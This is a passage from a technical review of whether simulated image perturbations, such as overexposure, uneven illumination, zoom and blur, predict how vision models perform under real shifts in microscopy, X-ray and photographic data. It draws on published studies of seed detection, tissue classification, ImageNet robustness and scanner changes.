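*Toward robust and high-throughput detection of seed defects in X-ray images* (Hamdy, Charrier and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that find each seed in an X-ray image and classify it, for example as a bean with or without insect damage. The group changed one setting at a time on a real X-ray machine, testing 15 to 25 kilovolts (standard 25), exposures of 1 to 19 seconds (standard 19) and magnifications of 1 to 6 (standard 2).

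The table gives F1 scores in percent for three detection networks trained only on pictures taken at the standard settings.

| Seeds and network | Standard settings | Voltage varied | Exposure time varied | Magnification varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faba bean, Faster R-CNN | 95.0 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 75.0 |
| Faba bean, YOLOv5 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| Faba bean, SSD | 91.2 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 68.2 |
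| Sugar beet, Faster R-CNN | 85.4 | 76.3 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Sugar beet, YOLOv5 | 73.9 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| Sugar beet, SSD | 74.0 | 53.9 | 69.8 | 66.7 |

Changing the exposure time lowered the bean networks' scores by between 1.5 and 8.5 points. On sugar beet, two networks lost about 4 points and the third gained slightly. Each column comes from a separately collected set of images, so small differences may reflect easier or harder seeds. Each score also combines all the exposure times, so it doesn't show how the networks did on the shortest ones.

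No exposure was longer than the standard 19 seconds, so these results cover only underexposure. The voltage test gives some evidence about overexposure. At high voltage, empty beet seeds became completely saturated and almost invisible, and some networks missed them. Unlike turning up a lamp, raising the voltage also changes how much radiation passes through the seed, but simulated clipping would be expected to cause the same kind of error.

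*Prostate cancer tissue mapping and stratification using DRAQ5 and Eosin fluorescent labels* (Papachristos, Spezi and colleagues, 2026) tested noise separately from brightness. Its networks classify small squares of stained prostate tissue as healthy, low-grade cancer or high-grade cancer, two classes at a time. The microscope averages several scans of the tissue, so using one scan instead of eight makes the random noise about 2.8 times as large (the square root of 8) without changing the average brightness. With one scan, the AUC for separating high-grade cancer from healthy tissue fell from 0.944 to 0.886, even though the training images included some with artificial noise.

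Scaling an image by a brightness factor leaves out the change in noise that comes with a real change in exposure. Real dim images are noisier, so a simulated test of them is probably too easy. With overexposure, the missing effect is a small reduction in noise, and clipping is likely to matter much more.

Simulated overexposure treats clipped pixels correctly, because real overexposure also erases differences above the maximum value. But it can easily clip too many or too few pixels, or the wrong ones. A network's drop in performance on simulated images is a reasonable forecast of its drop on real ones only if the tester has matched the share and location of clipped pixels to real overexposed images. None of these studies compared a network's errors on images matched in this way.

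### Changing the real magnification or lens

In the seed experiment, varying the magnification lowered the bean networks' scores by 11 to 23 points, more than changing the voltage or exposure time did. The sugar beet networks lost only 2 to 7 points. At magnifications of 5 and 6, some of Hamdy and colleagues' best networks still misclassified beet seeds with one germ, or empty seeds, as seeds with several germs. Seeds with several germs are naturally larger, so size was a useful clue until the magnification changed, and digital zoom would cause the same kind of error.

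Hamdy and colleagues also trained the networks on digitally altered images, including seeds resized to between 0.5 and 4 times their original size. Scores on beans photographed at varied real magnifications then rose from between 68 and 79 to between 97 and 99, a gain of 21 to 29 points. Scores on beans photographed at the standard settings rose by 4 to 9 points. Training on digitally resized seeds therefore seems to have prepared the networks for real magnification, which suggests that digital resizing and real magnification share important effects.

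The evidence is indirect because the new training also rotated seeds, varied brightness and contrast, added noise and balanced the number of examples in each class. The group did not score the original networks on digitally resized test images, so nobody can compare the simulated drop with the real one. In an X-ray machine, magnification depends on the distance between the seed and the detector, whereas a microscope user normally changes it by switching objectives.

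Papachristos and colleagues imaged the same tissue with pixels covering 0.69, 0.52 and about 0.35 micrometres, and their networks' scores stayed much the same. This did not test wrong magnification, because the group appears to have cut every square to the same real width, about 246 micrometres, before resizing it to 256 pixels. Each pixel that reached the networks then covered about 0.96 micrometres, and a nucleus appeared the same size at every microscope setting. The result supports Yang and colleagues' advice to resample new images to the pixel size of the training images. A laboratory that skips this step could still see a large drop in scores.

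Changing the lens had a much larger effect. Papachristos and colleagues replaced the 20× objective with a 10× one but kept the pixel size at 0.52 micrometres, so objects stayed the same size in the image. The AUC for separating low-grade cancer from healthy tissue fell from 0.811 to 0.502, which is no better than chance. The AUC for separating high-grade from low-grade cancer fell from 0.661 to 0.570.

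Since the scale had not changed, the cause was probably the optics. The 10× lens accepts light over a narrower angle, so it collects about a third as much of the emitted light, and the finest detail it can resolve is about 1.8 times as coarse. Realigning the images after the lens change may have added some error, but the pixel-size test also required realignment, and scores there did not drop much. A separate network that outlined healthy and cancerous tissue performed consistently with both lenses, so the lens's effect depended on the task.

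Digital zoom does the reverse of this experiment, changing the size of objects but not the optics. A network can therefore pass a zoom test and still fail with a new objective. Zoom is a good guide when a laboratory has entered the wrong pixel size or changed to a camera with smaller pixels. For a change of objective, it leaves out the change in optics, which the lens experiment suggests can determine whether the network works.

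Even a real defect does not always lower a model's score. Papachristos and colleagues focused the microscope at five depths and ranked the resulting images by sharpness. The three classification networks did best on the second, third and fourth sharpest images rather than the sharpest. The training set included artificially blurred images, which may be why slight blur did no harm.

### Changing the real illumination

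None of these experiments changed only the pattern of light across the picture. Direct sun probably lit the strawberry plants unevenly as well as brightly, but Wang and Choi selected their frames by hour and saturation and did not measure the unevenness. A simulated gradient therefore has to be judged by how closely it follows the physics.

A real lamp gradient multiplies the signal, so an added ramp like Yang and colleagues' doesn't reproduce it accurately. Multiplying the image by a measured map of the lamp's brightness is closer to the real defect, but it gets the noise wrong, just as a brightness factor does. In a corner that receives half as much light as the centre, the real noise is about 1.4 times as large relative to the signal, so the simulated corner is less noisy than the real one.

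This error is probably modest. In the prostate experiment, a 2.8-fold increase in noise lowered AUC by about 6 points. That increase is twice the one in a half-lit corner. The error would be larger in very dim corners, and software that brightens a corner to correct the gradient would also amplify the noise there.

A laboratory could test this for uneven illumination with equipment it already has. It could photograph the same cells with the lamp centred and then misaligned, and measure both light patterns on a uniform fluorescent slide. Dividing the misaligned pattern by the centred one gives a map that simulates the misalignment when applied to the centred images. If the network then makes different errors on the simulated and real versions, the difference must come from something the map leaves out, such as noise, stray light or bleaching between the two exposures.

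## Do scores on perturbed images predict scores on real shifts?

A perturbation can rank models correctly even if it misrepresents the real defect, as simulated overexposure did on the strawberry leaves. Whether scores on perturbed images predict real performance therefore depends on whether the laboratory wants to know the ranking of the models, the direction of the change in their scores, or the size of that change.

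Suppose three classifiers lose 4, 6 and 8 points on perturbed images. On unaltered images from a new microscope, the first gains 1 point, the second loses 1 and the third loses 3. The perturbation test puts the classifiers in the right order, but its predictions are 5 points too low for all three, so it predicts a loss for the first classifier instead of a gain.

Researchers measure agreement on direction as the share of cases in which the predicted and real changes have the same sign. For size, they use the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the predicted and real changes (5 points here). For the order of models they use correlations. Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Kendall's τ uses only their order and compares the models two at a time:

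τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.5 means that the test orders three pairs in four correctly. At 0 it does no better than tossing a coin.

### Corrupted and unaltered photographs

Accuracy on ordinary, unperturbed test images is already a strong predictor of accuracy on real shifts. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's own test set. For the 78 standard models, which were trained on the usual images with no special attempt at robustness, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly (*r*² = 1.00 after rounding).

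A perturbation test is therefore worth running only if it adds something to the ordinary score. Effective robustness isolates that addition by subtracting β, the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a standard model. To find β, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the standard models on a log-odds scale:

log(β/(1 − β)) = *a* + *b* · log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *c* is a model's ordinary accuracy, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants.

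The group then asked whether models with high effective robustness on corrupted images also had it on unaltered images. The table gives Pearson correlations between the two, calculated without the standard models.

| Unaltered test images | Average of all corruptions | Brightness | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
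| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. The correlation was higher for the video frames, perhaps because video often contains motion blur and compression, which are among the corruptions.

These modest correlations depend on how the tester handles the image files. The brightness column comes from images that the group brightened in memory with its own code. With the published ImageNet-C files, which carry light JPEG compression, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.56 for ImageNetV2 and from 0.11 to 0.48 for ObjectNet. Even where scores are correlated, making a model more robust to a perturbation may not make it more robust to a real shift. A ResNet-50 that the group trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for the same network with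 ordinary training.

One reason for the low correlation with ImageNetV2 is that effective robustness on that set varied little. It ranged from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, and with 10,000 photographs the sampling error for one model is around half a point. But the narrow range also counts against the corruption tests as predictors, because robustness to corruptions varied much more. One ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted images averaged 58% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 42% for the ordinary version. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about the same, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by less than one point, and its effective robustness there was −0.08.

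The distortions in that network's training came from two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix combines simple edits at random, and DeepAugment passes each training image through a second network whose internal values have been scrambled. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment and disputed an early version of Taori and colleagues' conclusion. To test that conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs from the photo site Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry". They compared each network's errors on these photographs with its errors on four kinds of simulated blur. The table gives error rates in percent for five versions of ResNet-50.

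| Training | Ordinary ImageNet | Simulated blur | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With added speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| With AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| With both methods | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |

The networks rank in nearly the same order in the last two columns. Accuracy on ordinary images cannot explain this, since the network with the fewest errors on blurry images made slightly more errors than the standard one on ordinary images. Robustness therefore transferred from edited to unaltered images, but the gains were smaller on the unaltered ones. Combining both methods removed 20 points of error on simulated blur and 7 on real blur. Across nine of the ten networks compared (the tenth was far worse on everything), each point of improvement on simulated blur went with about a third of a point on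 real blur.

Hendrycks and colleagues called these results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is fair for blur but too strong for other shifts. They trained networks to recognise clothes in photographs with no zoom and medium-sized garments. The standard network scored 77.6 out of 100 on photographs like these, 48.7 on photographs with a medium zoom and 39.4 on photographs of small garments. DeepAugment raised the first score to 79.7 but barely changed the other two, which became 49.5 and 38.3. In a test on pictures of shop fronts, the standard network scored only 1.4 points lower when the pictures came from an older camera, so there was little for any method to recover. Every network's error rate roughly doubled when the pictures came from a different country.

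Taori and colleagues later added the DeepAugment networks to their comparison. The ResNet-50 trained with both methods had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, but DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. Robustness to corruptions carried over to real blur and unusual textures, but not to new photographs of ordinary scenes.

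More recent work also finds smaller gains on real data. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), training first on a large image collection raised the average score of a small network, ResNet-18, from 62.4 to 81.5 on datasets where the researchers controlled the shift, but only from 53.9 to 61.6 on real-world datasets. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), AugMix did well at matching a network's stated confidence to its accuracy on corrupted images, but did poorly on a collection of real shifts that includes tissue slides from different hospitals.

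In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found them generally not robust to edits such as changes in brightness and contrast. Their robustness measures could predict how much such edits would reduce performance on downstream tasks, but this prediction applies to edited images rather than real shifts. None of these three studies repeats the 2020 comparison across a large set of models, so the low correlations found in 2020 may not hold for today's models.

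### Street scenes in bad weather

Agnihotri and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks were all trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken in typical weather, mostly in German cities. They applied 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to other Cityscapes images at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak for this task and severity 5 too strong. They then compared the networks' scores on these corrupted images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

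| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Each network's score on its worst corruption correlated slightly more strongly with its score on real weather than its average score across corruptions did. Two other ways of scoring the networks gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86.

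The individual correlations are too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The study lists 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor for this dataset. If these are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and about −0.13 to 0.60 for brightness. Snow is clearly the better predictor, but brightness could be useless or moderately useful. Oddly, simulated frost, which overlays a picture of frost on the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

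These correlations use raw scores, so general ability could produce them, especially since the networks range from a 2015 U-Net to designs from 2023. The standard way to remove this influence is a partial correlation. If *x* is the score on corrupted images, *y* the score in real weather and *z* the ordinary score, then

partial correlation = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 · *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

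Agnihotri and colleagues did not make this correction, and its effect could be large or small. The correlation of 0.759 would fall to 0.33 if the ordinary score had a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two scores, but only to 0.68 if those correlations were 0.5.

General ability probably explains part of the 0.759. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, found "some correlation" between a network's ordinary score and its score under the worst corruption on another dataset. There were exceptions, such as the older design DeepLabV3, which did poorly on corrupted images. The weak result for brightness suggests that general ability doesn't explain all of it. Brightening usually does little damage compared with other corruptions, so scores on brightened images should be close to ordinary scores. If the brightened-image scores barely predict performance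 at night, ordinary scores probably don't predict it well either.

The comparison between brightness and night has a simpler flaw, which is that the brightness corruption lightens daytime pictures, whereas night darkens them. The published code adds a constant to the brightness of every pixel and clips the result. At severity 3 the constant is 0.3 of the full range, about the same as in the strawberry simulation. A network could perform well on images with washed-out skies and still fail on a dark road with glaring headlights. The 0.270 is therefore no evidence against darkening images to simulate night, and almost no evidence on whether simulated overexposure predicts performance under real overexposure.

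### Generated images of another scanner

Stammel and colleagues measured changes in performance instead of raw scores and reported all three kinds of agreement. Their main experiment used two makes of scanner, Philips and IDC, and PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. The experiment had five steps.

1. The group trained its image generator on X-rays from both scanners.
2. It trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on images from one scanner only. Three network designs, three random seeds and two scanners gave 18 classifiers.
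3. It built a real test set from the other scanner, choosing images so that the mix of pneumonia cases and age groups matched the original test set.
4. It used the generator to convert held-out X-rays from the first scanner into versions that looked as if they came from the second, with the same number of images and pneumonia cases as in the real set.
5. It also applied five simple edits to the original test images: a brightness curve with exponent 1.7, contrast × 1.7, brightness × 1.5, sharpness × 2.5 and a slight blur.

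For each classifier, the group then compared the change in average precision on the generated or edited images with the change on the real ones. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks images with pneumonia above the rest.

Matching the test sets was essential because average precision depends on how common the disease is. About 6% of images in the IDC test set and 2% in the Philips test set showed pneumonia, so a classifier guessing at random would score about 0.06 on the first and 0.02 on the second. Without matching, a score could have tripled with no change in the classifier's skill.

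In a second experiment, nine classifiers learned to sort mammograms into four breast-density categories using images from one scanner. The group then tested them on images from three other scanners. The table compares the generated images with the best of the five edits.

| Real shift | Generated images, *r* | Generated images, τ | Best edit, *r* | Best edit, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
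| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| Chest X-ray, both | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower | lower |

Scores on the generated images also predicted whether performance would rise or fall. Classifiers did worse on Philips images and better on IDC images, and the scores predicted this correctly for every combination of model and shift. In mammography, they predicted the right direction in 96% of cases. Scores on the simple edits did not predict the improvement on IDC, which is unsurprising because degrading an image rarely improves a classifier's performance.

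The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence about ranking than it seems, because it pools nine classifiers that were moved to Philips with nine that were moved to IDC. Performance fell in the first group and rose in the second, so any method that correctly predicts which scanner is harder will produce two well-separated clusters of points and a high *r*, even if it cannot distinguish between classifiers within a cluster.

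The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, 81 of which contain one classifier from each cluster. If all nine classifiers tested on Philips got worse, all nine tested on IDC improved, and the generated images predicted the direction of every change correctly, then all 81 pairs were in the right order. A Kendall's τ of 0.49 corresponds to 114 correctly ordered pairs in total, which would leave 33 among the 72 pairs of classifiers facing the same change of scanner, slightly fewer than the 36 expected by chance. In that case, the method predicted whether each change of scanner would generally help or hurt classifiers, but could not help a hospital choose among them.

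The experiment that changed scanner and sex together gives better evidence that the scores can rank classifiers. It had four clusters of nine classifiers, and differences between clusters alone cannot explain a τ of 0.83. Even if every pair from different clusters was in the right order, at least about 90 of the 144 pairs within clusters (63%) must have been as well.

The results for the generated images are more mixed when judged by the size of the errors. The table shows the mean absolute error in points, for average precision on the X-rays and AUC on the mammograms.

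| New scanner | Generated images | Best simple edit | Brightness × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, Philips | 1.7 | 4.1 (sharpness) | 4.5 |
| X-ray, IDC | 3.2 | 3.1 (blur) | 8.6 |
| Mammogram, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 (brightness curve) | 3.7 |
| Mammogram, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 (contrast) | 0.5 |
| Mammogram, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 (brightness curve) | 1.6 |

For Philips and Clearview, the generated images were far more accurate than the edits. On IDC, a slight blur predicted the size of the change equally well but got the direction wrong. On the Senograph, the generated images underestimated the drop almost as badly as the edits did. All five edits beat the generator on Lorad, but this is probably weak evidence that they predict real shifts. They hardly changed the mammogram scores, and a test that predicts almost no change will look accurate whenever the real shift is nearly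 harmless.

The design favoured the generator, which had trained on images from the target scanner, though not on the test patients. The edits used no information about that scanner. They were also applied at one strength for all models and scanners, and Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the best strength probably varies. A fairer comparison would let the edits use unlabelled images from the target scanner too, for instance by adjusting brightness and contrast until the edited images matched them. The group describes its edits as representative stress tests, not as the best available predictors.

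The 18 results are also far from independent. They share designs, training images and two real test sets, which contained 153 and 121 pneumonia cases. If the IDC set contained easy cases by chance, all nine classifiers tested on it would score higher. The group recognises this and reports the correlations without significance tests. The experiment shows that scores on five generic edits were poor predictors of scores after a change of scanner, but it did not test whether brightening an image predicts the effect of real overexposure.

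### Fitting a predictor to many altered test sets

Another approach is to train a model on perturbed images to predict a classifier's accuracy. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made thousands of altered copies of a labelled test set, measured a classifier's accuracy on each, and fitted a model that predicts accuracy from the images alone. They could then apply this model to real images without labels.

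For handwritten digits they made 3,000 altered sets, and for photographs of 12 kinds of object 1,600. Each set got new backgrounds and a combination of three edits chosen from six, including brightness, contrast, rotation and sharpness. To describe a set, they took the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer for all its images and calculated their average μ and covariance Σ. The Fréchet distance compares these with the values μ₀ and Σ₀ for the training images:

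distance = ‖μ₀ − μ‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ − 2(Σ₀Σ)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Across the altered sets, accuracy fell as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to this relation. They also trained a small neural network that took the distance, the averages and a summary of the covariances as input. For comparison, they used a rule that counts an answer as correct whenever the classifier's confidence is above 0.7. The table gives true and predicted accuracy in percent on five real datasets.

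| Real test set | True accuracy | Confidence rule | Distance alone | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 10.1 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 93.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The classifier was trained on clean black-and-white digits. The small network predicted that the classifier's accuracy would fall to about 27% on photographs of house numbers, using no labels from that set.

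The method did much worse on photographs. Its typical error was 3.0 points, but the three true accuracies differ so little that guessing 89.5% for all of them would have had the same error. It also ranked ImageNet above Caltech, when the true order was the reverse. The confidence rule did better here, with a typical error of 1.5 points. But its error grew to 7.0 points when Deng and Zheng raised the threshold to 0.9, and nobody can know which threshold to use without labels.

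An image's distance from the training images can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to classify. The Caltech pictures have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, which make them unlike the training images but easy to classify. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that zooming changed stem cell images a lot but harmed the network less than the change suggested.

This approach would let a microscopy laboratory cover defects that occur together by applying random mixtures of overexposure, gradients and zoom. The laboratory also would not have to decide in advance which severity is realistic, because it would use the unlabelled images from the new microscope to find where they fall on the fitted relation. The main weakness is that the approach assumes the edits can approximate the real variation, as Deng and Zheng acknowledge. If the new images contain a cell type that was absent from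 training, the predictor will still produce an estimate, but it will be wrong.

Deng and Zheng's predictor works for one classifier and must be refitted for each new one. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a predictor on many classifiers together so that it can estimate the accuracy of classifiers outside that set. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares ways of ranking performance without labels, on corrupted images and on real shifts including ObjectNet. Scores based only on confidence could become unreliable under shift. Scores that also measured how varied the predicted classes were agreed best with the true rankings, since a failing classifier often predicts the same few classes for all images.

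### Why the findings differ

The correlations a study finds depend heavily on how widely its models vary in ability. Agnihotri and colleagues compared networks from eight years of research, and scores on corrupted images distinguished the weak networks from the strong ones. Oala and colleagues' twelve blood-cell networks were nearly equal in ability, which may be why corruptions and realistic processing changes ranked them so differently. A laboratory could reasonably use a perturbation test to reject a poor model, but shouldn't expect it to show which of two good models is better.

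How well the scores predict also depends on whether the edit and the real shift change the same property of the image. Scores on simulated blur predicted well how networks ranked on real blur, and the same was true of snow. The average score over many corruptions poorly predicted scores on new photographs of ordinary scenes, and scores on brightened images poorly predicted scores on night images. A laboratory worried about one known defect therefore learns more from a test of that defect than from a good average over fifteen others.

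The direction and size of a change in score are harder to predict because they depend on how much the new images differ from the old ones. A fixed brightness factor of 1.5, for example, is chosen without any information about the new microscope. The generated X-rays and the fitted predictors did better mainly because they used unlabelled images from the new source. A laboratory can do something similar on a small scale by measuring clipping, shading and pixel size in its new images and setting the severity of each simulated change to match.

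If the laboratory has such images, it can also label some of them. With 100 labelled images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. Deng and Zheng's predictor typically has about the same error on photographs, but labelling doesn't require assuming that the edits resemble the real shift.

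## Which errors come from the imaging and which from the sample?

Testing a model on a hundred labelled images from a new laboratory can show that its accuracy has fallen, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the lamp caused the drop, someone can adjust it or correct the images, but if the model was not trained on a certain type of cell, it usually needs new training images. Tests with overexposure, uneven illumination and wrong magnification simulate only changes in imaging, so a tester also needs to know how much of a real drop in accuracy these tests could have predicted.

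### Five kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, divide shifts into five kinds by asking what causes what. They write *Y* for the label, *X* for the image and *Z* for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. With a skin cancer confirmed by biopsy, the disease changes the skin, and the skin determines the image. The probability of any combination of the three is then a product:

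*P*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*Y*) · *P*(*Z* | *Y*) · *P*(*X* | *Z*)

The vertical bar means "given". *P*(*Y*) is how common each diagnosis is, *P*(*Z* | *Y*) is how the disease shows in the body, and *P*(*X* | *Z*) is how the instrument turns a body into an image. In most segmentation tasks, a person draws the label by looking at the image, so the label comes last:

*P*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*Z*) · *P*(*X* | *Z*) · *P*(*Y* | *X*)

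Each kind of shift changes one of these factors. The examples are for a laboratory that studies malaria in blood cells.

| Shift | Factor that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | *P*(*X* \| *Z*) | a new camera or lamp setting |
| Population | *P*(*Z*) | patients with smaller red blood cells |
| Prevalence | *P*(*Y*) | fewer infected cells |
| Manifestation | *P*(*Z* \| *Y*) | parasites at a later stage of growth |
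| Annotation | *P*(*Y* \| *X*) | trainees instead of specialists label the cells |

Overexposure, an illumination gradient and a zoom change only *P*(*X* | *Z*), so they simulate acquisition shift. Zoom can resemble a population shift because it makes cells look larger, but it also enlarges the texture inside each cell, and naturally large cells may not have enlarged texture.

A change in prevalence can increase the share of alarms that are false, even if every kind of cell looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of infected cells and 90% of uninfected ones. If 500 of 1,000 cells are infected, it flags 450 infected cells and 50 uninfected ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. If only 100 are infected, it flags 90 of each, so half its alarms are wrong. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. Castro and colleagues describe a correction that weights each training example by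 how common its class is in the new setting, relative to training. If the first mix was the training set and the second is the new setting, the weights would be 0.2 for infected cells and 1.8 for uninfected ones.

Other sample shifts are harder to correct. If a disease looks different in the new patients, reweighting won't help without strong assumptions about the difference. Population shift is harmless in theory when people derive the labels from the images, because the rule linking image to label stays the same. In practice, it is harmless only if the training images already cover the new anatomy.

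Castro and colleagues determine whether a label depends on the image by asking whether editing the image before it is labelled could have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, but a hand-drawn outline might change. Suppose a nucleus has a true radius of 15 pixels, and overexposure brightens its blurred edge until the radius appears to be 17. If a network outlines the larger disc, its overlap with the original outline, which a perturbation test keeps, is 15²/17², or 0.78. An annotator working from a real overexposed picture might also draw the larger disc, which would make the overlap 1. The measured area is 28% too large in both cases, but only the perturbation test reveals the error.

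A laboratory can also create an acquisition shift without buying a new instrument. Castro and colleagues point out that this happens when a laboratory discards noisy or low-contrast images but the model later receives such images in use. Cell-profiling laboratories routinely remove blurred images, and *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* describes software that measures saturation and uneven lighting for the same purpose. A perturbation test suits this situation because it puts back the kind of image that the laboratory removed.

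Not everyone keeps the five kinds apart. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the term "conditional shift" for any change in *P*(*X* | *Y*), the images that go with a given diagnosis, whether the scanner or the patients caused it. If the disease affects the image only through the anatomy, the factors above show why the two causes are hard to tell apart:

*P*(*X* | *Y*) = Σ *P*(*X* | *Z*) · *P*(*Z* | *Y*), summed over every possible anatomy *Z*

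A change in either the imaging or the sample changes the images. Software can therefore measure how much the pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals differ, but it can't determine from those images alone whether the difference comes from the scanner or the patients. A method like ADDA, which retrains a network until it responds similarly to both sets, may remove real differences in the disease along with the scanner's effect.

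### Missed, false and merged objects

Blur and noise often make a model miss objects, but missed objects do not always spoil the measurement. *DNAi* (Playout, Mehrjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that measures strands of newly copied DNA. Biologists give dividing cells two chemical labels in turn, stretch the DNA on a slide and stain it, so each strand appears as a red segment next to a green one. The ratio of the green length to the red shows, for example, whether a treatment has damaged the new DNA.

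Playout and colleagues simulated blur and noise on one image with about 300 detected strands. Four versions of the program lost between 48% and 66% of the strands at the strongest blur, and between 24% and 39% at the strongest noise. Yet the median ratio changed by less than 3.2%. They infer that the program missed strands of every ratio about equally. One image is weak evidence for that, but it shows that a laboratory could badly undercount strands and still get the right ratio.

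Changes in the sample can do more harm even when they cause fewer misses. In another experiment, the group digitally shortened one or both colours of each strand. For instance, removing half the green from a strand with a ratio of 1.2 should give a ratio of 0.6. The measured ratios mostly followed the expected ones, but diverged from them when some strands became too short for the program to find reliably. They agreed again when the group counted only strands that the program had found at every length.

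The same bias could arise in a real experiment. If a drug destroys new DNA, the most damaged strands will be the most likely to go missing, and the surviving strands will make the drug look safer than it is. The program also discards strands with only one colour, so it would leave out a strand that had lost its whole green segment. Missing objects matter most when they differ from the detected ones in the property being measured.

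Some false detections can occur only when both the sample and the image change. *A fully automated morphological analysis of yeast mitochondria from wide-field fluorescence images* describes a mutant yeast in which only a few cells carried the fluorescent label. Dead and unlabelled cells glow faintly on their own, and the glow became visible when software increased the contrast. The network then marked some of it as mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Increasing the contrast of images in which every cell was alive and labelled would probably not have exposed the problem.

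Some apparent errors come from the labels. *Label-free identification of protein aggregates using deep learning* reports that a network found clumps of protein that were missing from its reference labels. An automatic score would count those detections as false. Human labels also vary. When four experts marked DNA strands in the same 20 images for Playout and colleagues, they found 225 strands in total, but all four agreed on only 46. Each expert found between 44% and 80% of the total. Changing the annotator could therefore alter a program's apparent error rate as much as strong noise does, so comparing results from two laboratories that labelled their own images is risky.

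Merging two objects barely changes an overlap score. If a network fills a gap of 20 pixels between two nuclei of 700 pixels each, the overlap is 1,400/1,420, or about 0.99, but the network counts one nucleus instead of two. *Benchmarking of deep learning algorithms for 3D instance segmentation* avoids this by counting merged and split cells separately after adding noise, blur and changes of intensity. These counts still do not identify the cause, because blur and clipping can both close a gap between nuclei, and cells that grow more densely have smaller gaps to begin with.

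Zhong, Li and Yang (2024), in *Benchmarking robustness of deep neural networks in semantic segmentation of fluorescence microscopy*, isolate the effect of imaging by making their test images from finished masks of nuclei, mitochondria or the endoplasmic reticulum (a network of membranes inside the cell). A generative network turns each mask into a realistic fluorescence image, other software removes the background noise, and they then add a controlled amount of noise or blur. Because the mask exists before the image, the added noise or blur can't affect the label.

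The accompanying data release, *Robustness Benchmark Datasets for Semantic Segmentation of Fluorescence Images Updated* (2024), has six noise levels, with signal-to-noise ratios from 1 to 8. It also has five levels of uniform blur and five of blur that varies across the field. Zhong and colleagues tested ten networks and found that some that were robust on ordinary photographs did poorly on fluorescence images, so a microscopy laboratory should be wary of choosing a network by its ImageNet-C score. They got consistent results on unaltered images from different kinds of microscopy, which supports using the simulated images to compare networks. But the release covers only noise and blur, so it cannot show how the ten networks would handle overexposure, a lighting gradient or a change of scale.

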